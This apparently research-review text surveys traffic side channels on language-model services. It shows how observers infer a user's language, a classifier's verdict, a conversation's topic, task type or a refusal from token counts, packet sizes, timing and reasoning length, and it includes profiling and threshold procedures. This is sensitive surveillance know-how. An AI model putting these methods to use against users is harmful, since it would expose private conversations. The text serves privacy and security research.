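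This makes the attack harder for many languages when the observer has only the duration and size of the request. With OpenAI's current tokenizer, Hindi and Basque both take 1.61 times as many tokens as English in Serval's texts, so their average durations would be the same. With Qwen3's, the figures are 4.56 and 1.89, so the two languages would be easy to tell apart.

The same change may have helped an observer who also sees the size of the response. All these studies count tokens for the same content because they are about cost, but Zhang and colleagues' attack uses bytes per token. By that measure, a fairer tokenizer can increase the differences between languages. With OpenAI's previous tokenizer, the example sentence had 3.0 bytes per token in English, 2.8 in Korean and 2.4 in Hindi. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the figures are 3.4, 4.6 and 7.1. Hindi text still uses three bytes for every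 letter, but the new tokenizer encodes those bytes in far fewer tokens.

One greeting is weak evidence, but larger measurements show the same pattern. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer averaged about one Devanagari character, or three bytes, per token. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses a third as many tokens for the same Hindi text, so it should average around nine bytes per token. English stays between four and five on most tokenizers, so Hindi has gone from somewhat fewer bytes per token than English to about twice as many.

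Zhang and colleagues expected the attack to work better on English-centred models such as OpenAI's than on the translation models they tested, because the English-centred models' tokenizers treated languages so unevenly. That unevenness has shrunk a lot since, which complicates their prediction. The attack may well work anyway, because languages that need the same number of tokens for a text but different numbers of bytes still differ in bytes per token. Nobody seems to have published a test of the attack on a current general-purpose model.

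An observer also has to profile scripts rather than languages, because many people in India type Hindi in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same strings in both scripts and found that the Latin version took 8% more tokens than the Devanagari version on GPT-4o's tokenizer. But the Latin version is much shorter in bytes, because each letter takes one byte instead of three. Its density is therefore much closer to that of a European language than to that of Hindi in Devanagari.

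A profile made on one model won't carry over to another. Serval counted 84,000 tokens for a set of English articles with the tokenizer of Anthropic's current Claude models, and 52,000 to 54,000 with the other six tokenizers. Anthropic keeps this tokenizer private, as Google does with Gemini's, but both companies offer token counts, which are enough for an observer to make a profile. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of tokenizers for African languages, left both tokenizers out of its main comparison because it couldn't inspect their vocabularies.

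### Why one verdict gets a longer explanation

For the second attack, Zhang and colleagues studied applications that ask a model to name a class and then explain the choice. Companies use such explanations to improve accuracy and to let people check the result. The class may be a single word, so the length of the answer depends almost entirely on the explanation.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the model reads two arguments about the death penalty and decides whether they make the same point. Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, tended to write more when its verdict was "not similar". The study did not establish why. A plausible reason is that the model can explain a similarity by naming the shared point, but has to describe both arguments to explain how they differ.

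The application's developer can increase the difference without meaning to. Developers often put a few worked examples in the system prompt, each with an input, the right class and an explanation, and the model imitates them. If the examples for one class have longer explanations, the model's explanations for that class become longer too.

Zhang and colleagues tested both effects on 12 two-way classification tasks from a public collection. The tasks included deciding whether a social media post is intentionally offensive, whether a product review matches its summary and whether a search query is well formed. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a one-sentence and a three-sentence explanation for each example. In some prompts, both classes had explanations of the same length. In others, one class had short explanations and the other had long ones, which either matched or reversed the model's natural tendency.

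### Choosing the threshold

Longer inputs tend to get longer explanations whatever the verdict, so a fixed cut-off would partly sort messages by their own length. The observer uses a cut-off that rises with the input instead:

threshold = α × input bytes + β

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 60, and that "not similar" gets the longer explanations. For an input of 400 bytes the threshold is 80 tokens, so an answer of 95 tokens suggests "not similar". For an input of 1,000 bytes the threshold is 110, and the same 95 tokens suggest "similar".

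To find α and β, the observer sends the application 200 inputs, 100 for each class, and notes the class, the token count and the input size each time. They then choose the values that maximise

(P₁ + P₂)/2 − 0.5 × |P₁ − P₂|

where P₁ and P₂ are the precisions for the two classes. The second term penalises thresholds that do well on one class at the expense of the other. Precisions of 72% and 68% score 68, while 90% and 50%, which have the same average, score only 50.

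### How often the verdict leaked

The attack on Gemma2-9B had an average success rate of 63.1% when the explanations in the prompt's examples were all short and 66.7% when they were all long. The success rate is the average of the two precisions, and random guessing would score 50%. A developer careful enough to use examples of equal length would therefore still have a leak. It is modest on most tasks, but the success rate exceeded 75% on a few.

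When the examples reinforced the model's natural tendency, the attack's average rose to 72.9% with one example per class, 78.1% with two and 79.2% with three. When the examples opposed that tendency, the average fell to 55%. Opposing examples aren't a reliable defense, because on some tasks they only reversed the difference. The attack still reached 75% on a task about whether a follow-up question clarifies an ambiguous query.

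All of these figures are based on exact token counts. When Zhang and colleagues used response times from their own machine instead, they got 75.8% on Gemma2-9B with three reinforcing examples per class, a loss of 3.5 points. Most tasks lost less than a point, but the task about offensive posts lost almost 22. Its classes were badly unbalanced, and the rule for choosing the threshold had produced one that kept the two precisions close together but lowered overall success.

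Other models leaked too, but larger models did not consistently leak more or less than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues ran five of the tasks on seven models with reinforcing examples and exact counts. The success rate averaged 86.9% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Among the open models, it averaged 83.3% on Llama3.1-8B and 72.3% on Llama3.2-3B, but was about the same on the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters (76.0%), as on the smallest, with 2 billion (75.4%). Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's wording more random, from 0 to 0.7 changed the averages for Gemma2-9B and GPT-4o by only about two points. Counting only the cases where the model's verdict was correct raised the success rate by about one point.

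The attack succeeded 74.7% of the time against GPT-4o over the internet, using response times corrected by regular probes. This is well below the success rate with exact counts, but the attack was run on a commercial service that other customers were also using.

The test sets were designed to contain the two classes in equal numbers, so a success rate of about 75% is less informative when one verdict is rare. Suppose an observer who flags messages with long explanations catches 75% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 25% of the others. If half of all messages are urgent, three out of four flags are correct. If only one in ten is urgent, the observer flags 7.5 urgent messages and 22.5 others out of every 100, so three out of four flags are wrong. The observer also gets only one attempt per message, because each message has its own verdict.

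### When the verdict does not leak

The attack failed on one of the 12 tasks with Gemma2-9B. The model had to decide whether an online comment was "hope speech", meaning encouraging and supportive, and its explanations were about equally long either way. The attack succeeded around 50% of the time. Adding three examples per class should have increased the difference in length, but success dropped to 43.5%, worse than a coin toss. The examples, which were unequal in length, made a minority of explanations disproportionately long, and the threshold from the profiling data no longer fitted the test data.

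The same task did leak on GPT-4o, where success with exact counts was above 80%. Whether the length reveals a verdict therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a developer can't rule out a leak in an application by testing it on a different model.

Response length can also reveal a refusal. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* used generation times, measured by a program on the same computer, to guess whether a model had declined a request. On a small Qwen2.5 model, whose refusals were short, the guesses reached a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, where 50% is chance. Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prompts that broke its rules and answered the rest at full length, so there was no difference in time to detect. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals were 90 to 120 seconds shorter than its answers, but the attack still failed. In two of three runs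 the program could not tell where one request ended and the next began, and in the third its guesses were no better than chance.

When a model reasons before its verdict, the length of that reasoning can also give the verdict away, as the length of the visible answer does in the cases above. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a small model that reasons about whether a document supports a claim, then answers yes or no. The researchers sorted its answers into ten groups by the length of the reasoning. The model said yes too often in the groups with the shortest reasoning, apparently because it settled for superficial matches between the claim and the document, and too rarely in the groups with the longest. Short reasoning may therefore hint at a yes. But "too often" and "too rarely" are relative to how many claims in each group were actually supported, so the hint could disappear or even reverse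 if supported claims were more common in the groups with longer reasoning.

### What the observer has to know beforehand

Both attacks require the observer to know which application produced the traffic. To infer a language, the observer must also know that the user is translating, from which language, and with which model, and must have profiled every language the user might plausibly choose. If the user picks a language that wasn't profiled, the method still returns the closest one that was. The observer must also see the sizes of both the request and the response, and know which requests come from the same person.

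To infer a verdict, the observer must know the exact task and have about 200 inputs that together produce both classes. They don't need to see the system prompt or its examples, because they build the profile by sending their own inputs to the real application, where the hidden examples affect their answers just as they affect the victim's. Some applications choose different examples for each request from a large collection. Zhang and colleagues expect those applications to leak in the same way if explanations in the collection are longer overall for one class, but they did not test this.

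Profiles of verdicts stay usable for longer than measurements of server speed. In the GPT-4o experiment, one profile worked for all five days of attacks, while the speed measurements had to be no more than minutes old. An observer can also record traffic first and make the profile later, as long as the developer hasn't changed the model or the prompt in the meantime.

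## How much does timing alone reveal about the topic or the task?

An observer of a streamed answer can record when each packet arrives, so an answer of 300 packets gives 299 intervals as well as a total duration. Several research groups have trained classifiers on such sequences to guess what a conversation is about. Their best results usually also depend on packet sizes, which providers have started to disguise, so it matters how much timing reveals on its own.

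"Timing" covers several things in these studies. The intervals between packets add up to the duration of the stream, and they show whether the packets came evenly or in bursts. The number of intervals also gives the packet count, which roughly tracks the length of the answer. A good score from timing therefore doesn't show that duration alone would be enough to identify the topic or task.

### One question among thousands

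McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model word a question about this in 100 ways, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each wording 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora sent once each. They added random spaces to make every request unique, so that a provider's stored results could not distort the timing.

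They then trained three kinds of classifier: a recurrent neural network, a small language model adapted to read numbers, and a program that combines many decision trees. They trained each kind on the packet sizes alone, on the intervals alone, and on both. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering wordings for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings they had not seen.

The score they report is the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each recorded conversation a number, and the observer flags every conversation above some threshold. Recall is the share of target conversations that the observer flags, and precision is the share of flags that are right. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the curve, and the area under it is 100% for a perfect classifier. Flagging at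 random gives the same precision at every threshold, equal to the share of targets in the data. Here that share is 10,000 out of 21,716, so a random classifier would score about 46%, slightly below the 50% that McDonald and Bar Or use.

Their summary gives average scores of 93% to 97% from sizes, depending on the classifier, and 70% to 72% from timing. The figure for sizes is closer to a median than to an average. For the recurrent network, the 28 scores average 89% from sizes and 71% from timing, which is a little less than halfway from chance to a perfect score.

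The models differ widely. The table shows some of them, with the best score that any of the three classifiers reached (in percent):

| Model and host | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0 | 64.3 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Microsoft) | 99.9 | 61.0 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 99.4 | 65.4 | 99.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 99.9 | 74.9 | 99.9 |
| o1-mini | 98.9 | 64.6 | 98.9 |
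| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 97.1 | 77.8 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 91.0 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.6 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1 | 80.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 74.9 | 57.6 | 77.5 |

Across all 28 models, the best timing score ranges from 57.6% for Nova Pro to 85.4% for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's servers. These scores depend on the classifier. On Microsoft's copy of DeepSeek-R1, the adapted language model scored 46.3% from timing, no better than chance, while the recurrent network scored 61.0% from the same recordings.

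Reasoning models did not consistently leak more through timing than other models. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini leaked less than average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leakiest. But the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, which does not reason before answering, scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so reasoning probably doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score. McDonald and Bar Or did not score the wait before the first visible token separately, so their results don't show how much the length of hidden reasoning reveals about the topic.

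The host seems to matter as much as the model. GPT-4.1 nano leaked more through timing and less through sizes on Microsoft's servers than on OpenAI's. Google's models sent many tokens in each packet, about 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash by McDonald and Bar Or's estimate. This hides the sizes of individual tokens, which may be why timing did slightly better than sizes on these models. For most other models, adding timing to sizes changed almost nothing, but on Claude 3 Haiku the combination scored 11 points higher than either alone.

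### The length hidden in the timing scores

Two of the three classifiers need inputs of a fixed size, but answers differ in length. McDonald and Bar Or therefore set a standard length for each model, long enough for 95% of its answers, and padded shorter sequences with zeros. If the standard is 500 intervals and an answer has 300, the last 200 entries are zeros. The position where the zeros start reveals the number of packets in the answer, and a classifier can learn from it.

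Those zeros appear in both the size and interval sequences. A classifier that had learned only that money-laundering answers usually end around packet 300 would count as a timing attack in one column and a size attack in the other. McDonald and Bar Or did not test length by itself, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the 71% comes from length and how much from the pattern of intervals.

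The timing score suggests a rough upper limit on what the stream's total duration alone can reveal. The intervals add up to that duration, so an observer who has all of them knows at least as much as one who has only the total. If the classifiers used the intervals well, an observer with only the total would do no better. But a classifier trained on limited data can miss something, so a simple measurement sometimes works better than a complicated one.

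The test was also narrow. All 100 target prompts are versions of nearly the same question, and most would get a similar explanation that money laundering is a crime. The unrelated questions range from plant cells to coding bootcamps. A classifier that separates these two groups may have learned to recognise one kind of answer. The experiment included no topics closely related to money laundering, so we don't know whether the classifier could distinguish a question about it from one about tax evasion.

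### Six kinds of request

Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify the kind of task a user had set. They wrote 60 prompts, ten each for summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. They sent each prompt 100 times to each of ten open models, for a total of 60,000 recordings. For each model, they trained a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12. They did this five times so that every prompt was in a test set once.

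Their first problem was that the requests gave the category away. A request to summarise a text includes the text, so the median request in that category was 1,388 bytes, compared with 78 for mathematics. The request traffic alone was enough to name the right category 51.7% of the time, against 16.7% for a random guess. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore left the requests out and used 22 measurements of the response. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 76.7% for prompt categories, but its detailed results are lower:

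| Response measurements | Accuracy using only these (%) | Loss when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 67.4 | |
| Timing | 55.4 | 7.3 |
| Packet size | 49.1 | 8.3 |
| Rate | 42.2 | less than 0.1 |
| Volume | 37.1 | less than 0.1 |
| Order | 36.6 | 1.7 |
| Random guess | 16.7 | |

Of these measurements, volume, the total amount of traffic in the response, is the closest to the length of the answer. On its own, it more than doubled the rate of correct guesses, but removing it from the combined measurements did not reduce accuracy, because the others already contained the same information. Timing alone did considerably better than volume alone, so an observer who records when each packet arrives has an advantage over one who knows only how much text came back.

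Timing also did better than packet size here, the reverse of what McDonald and Bar Or found on most models. One likely reason is that McDonald and Bar Or gave their classifiers every packet size in order, which is nearly a list of token lengths, while Pouryousef and colleagues reduced the sizes to seven summary figures. Another is that Pouryousef's team ran the ten open models in their own setup, without the changing load of a public service.

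The classifiers confused code and mathematics more than any other pair. They labelled 16% of the code responses as mathematics and 15% of the mathematics responses as code. Both kinds of prompt tend to produce structured answers in several steps, and their average gaps between packets were closer than those of any other pair. Their response lengths and durations differed substantially, so a classifier that relied more on length might have separated them better, at least for these prompts.

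It is not settled why the gaps between packets vary with the category. Pouryousef and colleagues note that their measurements can't separate the effect of the time the model needs to generate a token from the effect of how the server packs text for delivery. If packing is responsible, a profile made on one server may be useless on another that runs the same model.

These results come from only 60 prompts. Sending a prompt 100 times shows how stable its traffic is, but not what the traffic of another prompt in the same category would look like. Each test had two prompts per category on average. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Accuracy varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 11 points around the 67.4%. The classifier had to pick one of six categories, so it would have assigned a request to one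 of them even if it fit none, such as a request for relationship advice.

Each classifier worked for only one model, so the observer also has to know which model is answering, and timing helps with that too. Using timing alone, Pouryousef and colleagues correctly identified which of the ten models was answering 66.5% of the time, compared with 95.7% using everything they measured. The typical gap between packets ranged from 19 to 52 milliseconds across the models, so each had a somewhat characteristic speed.

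### Teams of agents

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and may use tools such as a database between calls. Unlike the traffic from a single answer, an agent's traffic includes pauses while a tool runs, bursts of short exchanges, and rounds in which one agent waits for another.

Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, bug fixing, clinical reasoning and contract analysis. All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so differences between models could not reveal the task. In some runs a central planner assigned the work, and in others all the agents could talk to each other.

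The researchers removed every measurement involving packet sizes or amounts of data, leaving those such as intervals, idle periods, the number of bursts and the direction of traffic. Using the 100 most useful of these, a classifier identified the right task 58.7% of the time for teams with a planner and 54.0% for teams without one, compared with 10% by chance. With all the measurements, including sizes, its accuracy was about 86% and 85%.

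Timing therefore seems to reveal more about an agent's work than about a single answer, relative to chance. Some of this is not strictly timing, since workflow also includes the number and direction of exchanges. The researchers also made the recordings inside their own computer, with no internet in between. A profile also depended on how the team was organised. Even with sizes included, accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one kind of team and tested on the other.

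### When every answer has the same length

The pace of a response can reveal something even when its length can't. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) asked for only 150 tokens of output so that their attack could not rely on the length of the answer. The attack instead relied on speculative decoding and similar shortcuts, which make a model generate text faster when the text is easy to predict.

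Their simplest test used two requests, one for the first 50 numbers in order and one for 50 random numbers. On open models with five different shortcuts, they could tell the two apart almost every time from the intervals between packets alone. They then simulated users who asked for either medical advice or help with programming. After ten messages, the classifier identified the correct topic between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the shortcut, but it did much worse after a single answer.

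Carlini and Nasr also found signs of such shortcuts in commercial models. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones as on the harder ones.

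Answers of the same length can therefore take different amounts of time to generate. An observer who measures only timing could tell two 150-token answers apart if one was much more predictable than the other.

On Claude 3 Opus, timing alone at first distinguished the two number requests only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the time between packets was not always the time between tokens. Because each token added about 150 bytes of formatting, Carlini and Nasr could use a packet's size to work out how many tokens it held. With that correction, accuracy rose to 100%. Something similar may explain why sizes and timing worked so much better together on Claude 3 Haiku in McDonald and Bar Or's tests.

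Carlini and Nasr's last test involving topics used the ChatGPT website. They kept only the first 400 packets of each answer and discarded answers with fewer, again to exclude length. With 40 medical and programming questions, a neural network identified the topic from a single answer 79% of the time on GPT-4 and 82% on GPT-4o. It also picked the right language out of ten nearly half the time. But for the website they gave the network packet sizes as well as the intervals between packets, so these figures don't show how much timing alone reveals.

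Later work confirms that the usefulness of token timing depends on the service. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs whole conversations using packet sizes, but it first tested how well the grouping of tokens on arrival identified one of ten medical or legal labels. On DeepSeek's chatbot, accuracy was 73% for medical labels and 55% for legal ones. Through GPT-4o's programming interface, it was 10% to 11%, about chance, while token lengths gave 73% to 81%. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) combined timing with sizes to predict private attributes in medical and financial applications, with 50% to 90% accuracy on ChatGPT.

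A model's timing can also change without notice. Carlini and Nasr repeated their attack for a month using the timing profiles from the first day. The attack kept working on two Claude models and slowly got worse on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-3.5 it worked until near the end of the month, when its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### Finding one conversation in ten thousand

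In all of these experiments, the category an observer was looking for made up a large share of the traffic. Almost half of the conversations in McDonald and Bar Or's recordings were about money laundering, and Carlini and Nasr's simulated users asked about medicine half the time. On a general assistant, this share, called the base rate, is usually far lower.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the conversations on some topic and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that one conversation in 10,000 is on that topic. Among a million conversations, 100 are on the topic and the observer flags 80 of them. The observer also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate p,

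precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

which here is 80 / 50,075, or about 0.16%. More than 600 people come under suspicion for every one who actually discussed the topic. The classifier has still learned something, since a flagged conversation is 16 times as likely to be on the topic as a random one. To be right half the time, however, it would have to reduce its false alarms from 5% to 0.008%, or one in 12,500.

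McDonald and Bar Or project much better results for the same base rate. They report that an observer could reach 100% precision on 17 of the 28 models while catching 20% of the target conversations, and on eight models while catching half of them. An observer who accepts low recall can set a very strict threshold and flag only the clearest cases. Microsoft concludes in its summary of the research that an internet provider or government agency could reliably identify people who ask about specific sensitive topics, but adds that the precision figures are projections from limited test data.

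Those data have severe limits. The reported numbers imply that each test included about 2,340 unrelated questions, so "100% precision" means that the classifier made no false alarms among them. A single false alarm would be a rate of about four in every 10,000 conversations and would reduce precision at 20% recall to 4.5%. For four models, projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm produces.

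Zero errors in 2,340 attempts is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 780, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, precision at 20% recall would be 1.5%, so the experiment can't distinguish an observer that is always right when it flags a conversation from one that is wrong 98% of the time. Showing that the observer would be right at least half the time would have required about 150,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

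These projections are also poor evidence about timing. McDonald and Bar Or used their best attack for each model, and on all 17 of those models its success came mostly from the sizes. Timing scored no higher than 79% on any of the 17. It scored 80% or more on seven other models, but on those the projected precision at 10% recall was between 0.2% and 4%, even for an observer who could also use sizes. An observer with only the intervals would probably do no better.

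Watching the same person repeatedly could help. If each flag multiplies the odds of the topic by 16 and the flags are independent, three flags raise its probability from one in 10,000 to 29%, and a fourth raises it to 87%. But a person's false alarms are unlikely to be independent. Someone who often asks about banking law may set off a money-laundering detector every time.

In one test on real conversations, length revealed little about whether a user often asked about medical matters, even over many requests. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and tried to separate users who made at least a fifth of their requests about medical matters from users who made none. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen medical user gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other user, so 0.5 is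 chance. Length alone gave between 0.47 and 0.57, and the result was no better after 50 requests than after five, although fewer than 70 medical users had made 50. Counting how often an automatic router had sent a user's requests to the stronger of two models worked better, at 0.62 to 0.77.

The base rate is less of an obstacle when the observer has a narrower target. If one message in ten on a specialised medical service concerns a particular condition, the classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate is right about 64% of the messages it flags. The observer still has to do a lot of work beforehand. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) examines how companies could use traffic analysis to find unauthorised AI agents. The requirements it lists include a recording point on the network path and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, and it notes that the result is still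 only a probability.

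## What decides how long a reasoning model thinks, and what does that expose?

A reasoning model can spend most of its response time on tokens that the user never sees. An observer who estimates the number of these tokens learns something about a request only if the request influenced that number. If every request used exactly 2,000 reasoning tokens, for example, the count would reveal only the provider's setting. On the large providers' current models, a developer or user instead chooses a general level of effort, and the model adjusts the amount of reasoning to each prompt.

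### Who sets the length

The simplest control is a cap on the number of tokens, which the developer sends with each request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a hard cap on reasoning and visible text combined, and OpenAI and Google offer the same thing. The cap is only a maximum. OpenAI recommends that new developers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens, but a request with that cap may use only 300. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the cap cuts off a response that reaches it, sometimes before any visible text, without changing how the model allocates its reasoning.

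Some models also accept a separate limit for reasoning. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, describes two ways to set one in *Reasoning Tokens*. A developer can give a number of tokens, such as 2,000, or name an effort level, which OpenRouter converts into a share of the overall cap. "High" is about 80%, so with a cap of 16,000 tokens the model may use up to 12,800 for reasoning. Anthropic has dropped such limits on its newest models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a request that sets a reasoning budget for either model now returns an error.

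Effort levels have largely replaced numeric budgets. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", although GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none". Anthropic has five levels, with "high" as the default on Claude Fable 5.2 and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) introduced Google's equivalent, the thinking level, in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* as a control on the maximum depth of thinking. In ChatGPT, users choose the level with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

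None of these levels corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee a token count, and OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens for simpler tasks at any given level. In a coding agent, according to Hallie (2026) in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also affects the number of files the agent reads, the tools it uses and the steps it takes before reporting back. An observer might see those as extra rounds of traffic.

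The chosen effort level can change the length considerably. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) scores reasoning by dividing the percentage points of accuracy it adds by the factor by which it multiplies generated tokens. Moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, raised accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered the score from 1.147 to 0.683. Because accuracy rose, the token count must have grown by a factor of at least 1.147 / 0.683, or about 1.7. By the same calculation, it grew by a factor of at least 1.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test.

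With adaptive thinking, the model also decides whether to reason at all. According to Anthropic, Claude may answer a simple factual question directly but reason more deeply about a multistep mathematics problem. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at medium it may do so. At high effort it almost always reasons, and at the two levels above high it always does. Anthropic's list of models shows that developers can't turn adaptive thinking off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default.

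The wording of a prompt also affects how long a model thinks. A developer can write in the system prompt that Claude should respond directly when in doubt, and a user can add "Please think hard before responding." The amount of reasoning may therefore depend on hidden instructions as well as on the question. Such instructions don't always work. In Anthropic's tests, a line asking for less thinking did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, although it usually worked on its predecessor.

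With routing, the service instead chooses between a fast model and a slow one. OpenAI introduced routing in ChatGPT with GPT-5. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.1 Auto would continue to route each query to the model best suited to it, while GPT-5.1 Instant could itself decide when to think. The Decoder reported that by GPT-5.4, automatic switching had become an optional setting. With GPT-6, users mostly pick a level themselves, but OpenAI still offers business customers a setting that lets the Instant level add thinking automatically.

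A switch of model doesn't always depend on the prompt. For example, ChatGPT may change models because a user has reached a usage limit. Anthropic's fallback for declined requests does depend on their content. If Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline a request, a developer can have the service retry it automatically on an older model, such as Claude Opus 5. The retry takes time, and the older model may run at a different speed, so the response time could be a sign that a classifier declined the request.

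### What makes a model think longer?

Providers mostly say that a reasoning model thinks longer when a request is more complex. Thinking length varies widely even within one kind of task. The chess requests to GPT-5.6 used from 11 to more than 21,000 reasoning tokens. Some positions are harder than others, but the requests also went to different models in the GPT-5.6 family, and part of the variation must be chance.

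Reasoning can also be long without being useful. Wani and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning in 151 evaluation runs across seven benchmarks. Extra tokens improved accuracy most on tasks where each step constrains the next, such as competition mathematics, and little on hard questions that mainly test knowledge. A model can't recover a missing fact by thinking longer, but it may still produce a lot of reasoning. An observer who sees a long wait therefore can't conclude that the user asked for mathematics or code.

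With adaptive thinking, how long a model thinks depends on how complex a prompt seems to it, which may differ from how complex the prompt is. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the problems as easier on average when it was included. The experiment did not measure reasoning length, but if a model uses the same impression of difficulty to decide how long to think, it could think less about a problem that the passage has made harder.

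Akimitsu also added the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." to half of the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 56%, and the cost per correct answer rose from 2.8 to 3.1 cents. Multiplying accuracy by cost per correct answer gives the cost per response, which rose by about a quarter. Four extra words of input cost almost nothing, so the increase must come mainly from longer output. Some of that output was visible explanation, so we can't tell from the increase how much the hidden reasoning grew.

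The prompt's language could affect how many tokens a model uses to think, because tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others. Reasoning in Hindi would take more tokens than the same reasoning in English, and several times as many with some tokenizers. A model that always reasons in English would avoid this effect, though its thinking could still vary in length if the prompt's language made the task harder or easier for it.

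Ambiguous requests and requests near the limits of a policy probably take longer too. OpenAI mentions recovery from ambiguity among the uses of reasoning tokens, and Matthew Green notes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that applying a policy often requires reasoning. A model that weighs whether a medical question is safe to answer has more to think about than one that simply answers. But a model could respond to an unclear request with a quick question, or refuse an obviously forbidden one at once. These arguments are based on how the models work, and we would need measured token counts to tell which effect is larger.

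### How much does the length vary when the prompt stays the same?

A model picks its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), researchers at Wuhan University and other Chinese institutions measured this spread by generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

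Answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. For the average prompt, the standard deviation was 1.09 times the mean. The longest tenth of answers exceeded 4.62 times the median, and the longest hundredth exceeded 10.77 times the median. At these ratios, a prompt with a median answer of 200 tokens would produce more than 920 tokens once in ten attempts and more than 2,150 once in a hundred.

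Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed because very long outputs are much more common than a bell curve would predict. At every step, the model has some probability of picking a special token that stops generation. In some answers, that probability stays low for a long time, for example because the model has started a block of code or a detailed essay. If the probability were always the same, very long answers would be extremely rare.

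For example, suppose half of all runs stop with a probability of 1 in 100 at each token and half with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which gives an average length of 550 tokens. About one run in 300 would then exceed 5,000 tokens, compared with only about one in 9,000 if every run had the same stopping probability and the average were unchanged.

The Wuhan team allowed the stopping probability p to vary continuously from run to run. If values of p close to zero occur with a density proportional to p^(α−1), the probability of a very long output follows a power law:

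P(L > n) ≈ C / n^α

L is the output length, α describes how common the slow-stopping runs are, and C is a constant. With α = 2, an output is still a quarter as likely to exceed 10,000 tokens as to exceed 5,000. The team tested several standard distributions against the data. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, fitted 60.3% of the prompts. A log-t distribution, which is similar but has heavier tails, fitted 93.1%.

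These lengths come from ordinary chat answers, so they can't be applied directly to hidden reasoning. The same explanation should apply to reasoning, since a model also ends its reasoning by generating a closing token, and some lines of thought lead to more checking than others. Finding out whether reasoning lengths vary by a similar factor would take separate measurements.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for measuring instability, also describes how the same model can take different reasoning paths on the same task, at different costs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which identical runs of coding agents differed by up to a factor of 30. In its own experiments, the spread between runs grew almost in proportion to their average cost, so a task that costs ten times as much varies by roughly ten times as many dollars.

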